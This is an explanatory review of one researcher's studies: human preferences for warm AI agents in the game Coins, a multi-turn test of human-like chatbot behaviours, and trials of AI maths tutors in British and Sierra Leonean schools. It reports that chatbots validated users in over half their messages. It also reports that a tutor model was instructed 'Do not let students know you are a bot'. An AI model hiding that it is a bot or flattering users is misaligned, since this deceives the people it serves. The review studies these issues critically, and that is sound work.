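In September 2023, the journal *iScience* published a correction that fixed only a wrong label in a figure caption and did not change the results or conclusions.

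### Choosing a partner in Coins

McKee, Bai and Fiske examined choice more directly in a longer game called Coins. They presented the work at a conference in 2022 and published the journal version, *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, in 2024. In the game, two players of different colours move around a small room where coins in both colours keep appearing. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. If both players take whatever is nearest, about half of the coins are the wrong colour. The other player then loses 1 point per coin on average, which cancels the taker's gain and keeps the joint score near zero. Both players do better if they keep to their own colour.

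The team varied the agents in two ways. A social value orientation of 0° made an agent selfish, while 45° made it prosocial, so that it learned to leave the other player's coins alone. A "trembling hand" made an agent clumsy by replacing half of its moves with random ones. Combining the two settings gave four agents. Much as the researchers had intended, people saw the prosocial agents as warmer and those without a trembling hand as more competent.

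In study 1, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, rated the agent after each, and after every two games stated which partner they preferred. In study 2, another 99 people did the same under rules that added 2 points to every outcome, so nobody could lose points. Study 3 replaced stated preferences with a real choice. Each of its 301 participants played one game with one agent, rated it, and only then learned about a second game, which they could play with the same agent or alone. Because the ratings came before the choice, study 3 is better evidence that impressions guide what people do than the token game is.

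The table gives R², roughly the share of the variation in people's preferences that each kind of information accounts for. Study 3 used a different version of the statistic, so its figures are best compared only with each other.

| Information used | Study 1, stated | Study 2, stated | Study 3, real choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents people played with | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The participant's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
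| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Social perception predicted preferences best each time. It had the advantage of using two ratings against the score's single number, but it also came first on a measure that penalises extra predictors. It also benefits, in a way that is harder to correct for, from the fact that ratings and preferences are both opinions. Someone who simply liked an agent may have called it well-intentioned for that reason. Even in study 3, about three-quarters of the variation in choices remained unexplained.

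Nearly all of the predictive power came from warmth. McKee and colleagues had expected people to favour competent agents too, but in the first two studies people tended to prefer partners that seemed less competent, and in the third competence made no clear difference. They count their hypothesis as supported, though only its prediction about warmth was correct. The preference for less competent partners may partly reflect the game itself, in which a skilful selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins than a clumsy one. This probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because competence still mattered after the researchers allowed for people's scores. They suggest that their instructions may have made the game seem competitive, so that participants mistook selfishness for skill.

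The comments show that people reacted strongly to simple programs in a one-minute game. Some felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents, and one wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character". *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) extends this research from people's preferences among agents to their trust in them.

McKee and colleagues suggest that developers could use people's preferences as a training target, but warn that preferences do not solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. A measure also tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. In Coins, how warm an agent seemed was a fairly good guide to its design because players could watch what it did with their coins, but a chatbot can easily sound friendly whether or not its advice is good.

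### Human-like behaviour in chatbots

*The silicon service spectrum*, an independent study from 2024, found that people perceive chatbots mainly along the same two dimensions, warmth and competence, and that moderately competent chatbots seem the warmest. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures 14 chatbot behaviours that may lead users to attribute human qualities to a system. McKee was the seventh of its ten authors.

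| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, words such as "I" and "we" |
| Claims to have inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form, movement, senses |
| Building a relationship | Empathy, validating the user's feelings or opinions, sharing similar experiences, calling the user a friend or partner |

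Ibrahim and colleagues regard only some of these behaviors as harmful. Saying "I" is fairly harmless, but expressing empathy and attachment may encourage dependence, and validating a false belief can reinforce a delusion.

Most safety tests at the time examined a model's reply to a single message. This one automated whole conversations. The team wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot had liked doing as a child, and adapted each to eight situations, making 960 opening messages. The situations covered friendship, life coaching, career development and trip or gift planning, with two for each. The team chose these four uses because they differ in empathy and professionalism, citing the research on warmth and competence. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then played the user for five turns with each chatbot under test. Three other models judged every reply for 13 of the behaviours,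 and the team counted a behaviour as present if at least two judges found it. The team identified the pronouns with a simple word count. The judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

The team tested 2024 versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and found similar patterns of human-like behaviour in all four. Relationship-building was the most common kind, and all four models validated the user in more than half of their messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

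For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. A single-message test would have missed these cases, which is a good reason to use longer conversations. These late appearances don't establish that chatbots become more human-like as they talk, because four of the five turns come after the first, so a behaviour that occurred at random would often appear late too. The researchers also found that one human-like reply made another more likely in the next turn. They suggest that such replies may set a pattern, but a conversation about loneliness would probably draw out several of them anyway.

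To check whether the test captures what users perceive, the team asked 1,101 people to talk with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. Instructions hidden from the participants made the chatbot show either many of the behaviours or few. On average, people rated the version with many behaviours 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the version with few 3.25. They were also somewhat more likely to describe the version with many behaviours in language that fits a person.

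This supports the test as a measure of large differences. It is weaker evidence that the test can measure small ones, such as those among the four commercial chatbots, because the experiment compared two extremes of one model. The instructions also changed many behaviours at once, so the experiment doesn't show which ones made the chatbot seem human. Ibrahim and colleagues add that they simulated only short conversations in English, and that norms about empathy and validation differ between cultures.

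## Fairness, participation and the evaluation of AI tutors, 2021–2026

McKee has also written about who should have a say in AI research. In the DeepMind interview, he asks which research questions would take priority if marginalised communities helped set the agenda. According to the ASU+GSV Summit, he co-founded and leads DeepMind's LGBTQ+ employee group.

In the same interview, McKee names a paper on "queer fairness" as one of the two projects he is proudest of. He wrote the paper, *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021), with Nenad Tomašev, Jackie Kay and Shakir Mohamed. Most fairness measures compare how a program treats different groups, which works only if someone has recorded who belongs to which group. For example, a hiring program might wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified straight applicants and 20 per cent of qualified gay ones. An employer that records sexual orientation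 can see the gap, but one that doesn't sees only the overall rate, which is 10.5 per cent if one qualified applicant in twenty is gay. Collecting this information is difficult because disclosure can put people in danger and some identities don't fit the categories on a form. Tomašev and colleagues mainly described the problem rather than solving it, and called for methods that work without such records and for queer people to take part in the research.

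*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger, McKee and six colleagues, tested a way of asking people which rules an AI system should follow. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed that fair rules are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In one version of the experiment, participants gathered wood in a game where some players had dense woodland and others had few trees. They chose whether an AI assistant should raise the group's total harvest, mostly by helping players with dense woodland, or help the worst-off players. Across five studies with 2,508 people, participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice once they learned how it affected them. Participants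 chose only how an assistant should share out its help, so the result is a narrow basis for rules on other matters, such as privacy or honesty.

*Human participants in AI research* (2024), which McKee wrote alone, examined how AI researchers treat the people they study. Fewer than one in four papers with original human data at two leading AI conferences confirmed independent ethical review, informed consent or payment. McKee proposed guidelines that borrow from psychology but also cover matters more specific to AI, such as the large role of companies and the use of online workers to build datasets.

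*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), with William Agnew as first author and McKee as last, opposed proposals to replace research participants with language models. Supporters hope this would make research cheaper and its data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues replied that people take part in research partly to be represented in it and to influence it, and that imitating their answers with a model achieves neither. McKee's own projects use simulated people to train the network planner and to test chatbots for human-like behaviour, but in each case the researchers also recruited real participants.

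### Leading evaluations for AI for Education

McKee leads evaluations for DeepMind's AI for Education team, where he directs work ranging from expert assessments of how well models teach to large trials in schools, according to the ASU+GSV Summit. He also works with outside experts and communities to decide what educational AI should aim for. The summit's undated biography lists him as a Research Scientist, while other biographies list him as a Staff Research Scientist.

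The team's models belong to LearnLM, Google's project for adapting its AI to teaching. McKee was third author of the project's first evaluation report, *Towards responsible development of generative AI for education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024). Educators and developers had no agreed measure of good AI tutoring, so the team turned principles from research on learning into seven benchmarks, some scored automatically and others by people. On several measures, teachers and learners preferred the specially trained tutor to a version of Gemini that had only been instructed to act as a tutor. Such preferences can help developers improve a model, but students may like a tutor without learning more from it. Testing whether they learn more requires a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people or groups to a treatment or a comparison condition.

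### The Eedi trial in British schools

McKee and Bibi Groot of Eedi, which runs an online mathematics platform, led a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes seven weeks of ordinary classroom use in May and June 2025. Eedi's questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, and each wrong answer is linked to a common misconception. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then asked the same question again.

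The researchers assigned 91 students to receive a written hint about their misconception and 74 to chat with a tutor. Each time one of the 74 needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, handled both kinds of session. In the LearnLM sessions, they read every message before the student saw it, and edited or replaced any they would not have been happy to send themselves. The trial therefore compared teachers using AI with teachers working alone, and did not test AI by itself.

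LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4 per cent of them unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4 per cent if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Pace was the most common reason for changes, accounting for 44.3 per cent of them. LearnLM had instructions to guide students with questions, and it sometimes kept questioning students who had already understood. One tutor paraphrased a typical reaction as "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

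A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors, but the reviewers searched the messages that tutors had changed, so they would have missed any error that a tutor had overlooked and approved. The model's instructions also included the line "Do not let students know you are a bot". The students had agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might use AI, and a teacher checked each message, but the instruction is still somewhat at odds with McKee's work on chatbots that present themselves as people.

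The table shows how often students answered correctly after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row, which covers the next unit, is the best test of learning, because students who have just discussed a question with a tutor should usually get it right. Students did 5.5 percentage points better on the next unit after supervised LearnLM than after a human tutor alone. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, meaning that the true difference has a 95 per cent chance of falling in that range under the team's statistical model. The team put the probability that supervised LearnLM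 was better at 93.6 per cent, so an advantage is likely but not certain, and its size remains unclear. The probability that supervised LearnLM was better than written hints was more than 99.9 per cent.

Students switched between kinds of tutoring from one session to the next, so the team could not measure the effect of using either kind for months. Some tutors also said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the trial would have underestimated the difference between the two kinds of tutoring. Most tutors valued being able to help several students at once, but the trial's design did not let the team measure how much time AI saved, which matters greatly if the aim is to make tutoring affordable.

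A second trial addresses some of these gaps. Eedi's *Launched* (2026) describes a 12-week study of 1,525 students at ten schools that measures learning with a standardised mathematics test. The study compares ordinary practice materials, a human tutor alone, an AI tutor, and an AI tutor with extra information about each student. Eedi planned to report results in summer 2026. Human tutors again check every AI message, so this trial won't measure how well the AI teaches unsupervised either.

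### The Sierra Leone trial

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which students talked directly to the AI. They used Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads students through a problem with questions. The trial involved 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. McKee led the preparation of the report, according to its contributor list, and Fab AI led the evaluation.

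Within each school and grade, the researchers assigned about half the classrooms to Gemini and half to ordinary lessons. Teachers in the Gemini classrooms were to use it in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons, totaling 12 hours over eight weeks. In those lessons, they introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

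The main result is an intent-to-treat effect of 0.258 standard deviations. "Intent to treat" means that the comparison covers students according to the classroom they were assigned to, however much they actually used Gemini. This keeps the comparison fair, because keen students might use it more and would probably have done well anyway. A standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.258 would take a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. In simplified form, the team estimated the effect τ from this equation:

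$$y_{\text{end}} = \tau T + \beta y_{\text{start}} + \text{other terms}$$

Here *y* is a student's mathematics score, and *T* is 1 in a Gemini classroom and 0 elsewhere. The other terms adjust for reading scores and differences between schools and grades. Starting scores matter because the Gemini students began about 0.17 standard deviations behind.

| Estimate | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
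| Main result | 0.258 |
| Without adjusting for starting scores | 0.216 |
| Students who started one standard deviation above average | 0.445 |
| Students who started one standard deviation below average | 0.055 |
| Grade 7 | −0.078 |
| Grade 8 | 0.351 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the data are compatible with anything from a tiny benefit to a very large one. Adjusting for starting scores is standard practice and makes the estimate more precise, but without that adjustment the result is not statistically significant. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) calculated in the trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, that the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.257. Trials that can reliably detect only large effects tend to overestimate any smaller ones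 they find.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most, which the team acknowledges is the opposite of what it wants. The overall gain came from grade 8. The figure for grade 7 was small and negative, but it deserves little weight because only 16 of the classrooms were in that grade.

In DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion assumes students in low- and middle-income countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The result depends as much on how slowly many of those students progress as on how much the students in the study learned. It doesn't mean the students in the study covered more than a year of the curriculum in eight weeks.

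Ghahramani also contrasts the 69 per cent of students who reached 12 hours with the 5 per cent typical of voluntary educational technology, but these students used Gemini in lessons their teachers had scheduled. For those who reached 12 hours, the team estimates a larger effect of 0.380. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that students who used Gemini for less than 12 hours gained nothing.

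The trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the rest of the programme. The comparison classrooms had ordinary lessons, with no tablets or computers, no pair work in the same format, and no novelty from a new tool. A field worker at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems, which a school adopting Gemini by itself might struggle to match. The researchers tested students at the end of the programme, so they don't know whether the gains lasted.

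### Independent evidence on AI tutors

Google designed both trials with its partners, supplied the models and published the results. This does not necessarily make the trials biased, and the Sierra Leone team registered its plans in advance and used outside testers. Independent studies are less encouraging, partly because the AI's tasks in them are different.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment reported in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026) that AI teaches mathematics quickly and mostly accurately, but less effectively than a one-to-one human tutor. The same day, Tes reported on an AI tool that struggled to give high-quality feedback in *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026). The researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking", although the government planned to offer them to disadvantaged students.

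*Study: AI tutoring falls short of teachers in helping students master difficult problems* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a separate experiment by Megan Ennion, a doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge. Students aged 16 to 18 at one English college attempted hard mathematics problems in two 20-minute rounds, with help from Khanmigo (an AI tutor made by the non-profit Khan Academy), a teacher or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. Both kinds of tutor gave hints instead of answers. Students with a teacher solved the most problems, and 5.8 per cent of them felt stressed afterwards, compared with 19.2 per cent of those with Khanmigo and 32 per cent of those with web search. Students with Khanmigo reported trying harder than those with a teacher.

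These findings do not contradict the Eedi trial. Ennion's AI tutor worked alone, while Eedi's teachers could step in when LearnLM was about to frustrate a student. In Sierra Leone the alternative was an ordinary lesson, which is much easier to improve on than a private tutor. Ennion's experiment also measured what students could do with help during a short session, so it is weaker evidence about learning.

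A larger American trial illustrates the difficulty of getting students to use an AI tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low followed students at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those assigned to Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the AI added nothing to the benefit of the exercises alone. Oreopoulos and Low found that students seldom asked for help, with the median student messaging Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. By contrast, Eedi's platform started a tutoring session automatically after a mistake, and teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around Gemini. That may explain part of the difference in results, and it suggests that the results of an AI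 tutor trial also depend on how a school uses the tutor.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), identified only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers. Students generally did better while they had access to AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools designed to guide students' reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots, which favours the approach behind LearnLM. According to Eedi, the 20 studies include the first Eedi trial, so the review is not wholly independent of the company's evidence.

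The closest independent support for that trial comes from Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for human tutors to use. In a trial with 1,000 primary school students, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, according to Stanford's *Research Notes*. The gain reached nine points for students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Eedi's tutors were experienced teachers, so AI suggestions might help more when tutors are less experienced or less skilled.

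An outside test of Guided Learning itself should follow in 2027. In *EEF launches three landmark studies*, the Education Endowment Foundation announced a six-week trial in up to 51 English schools. The research company Verian will compare the feature with the usual help for mathematics homework, and students will take the final test in class.
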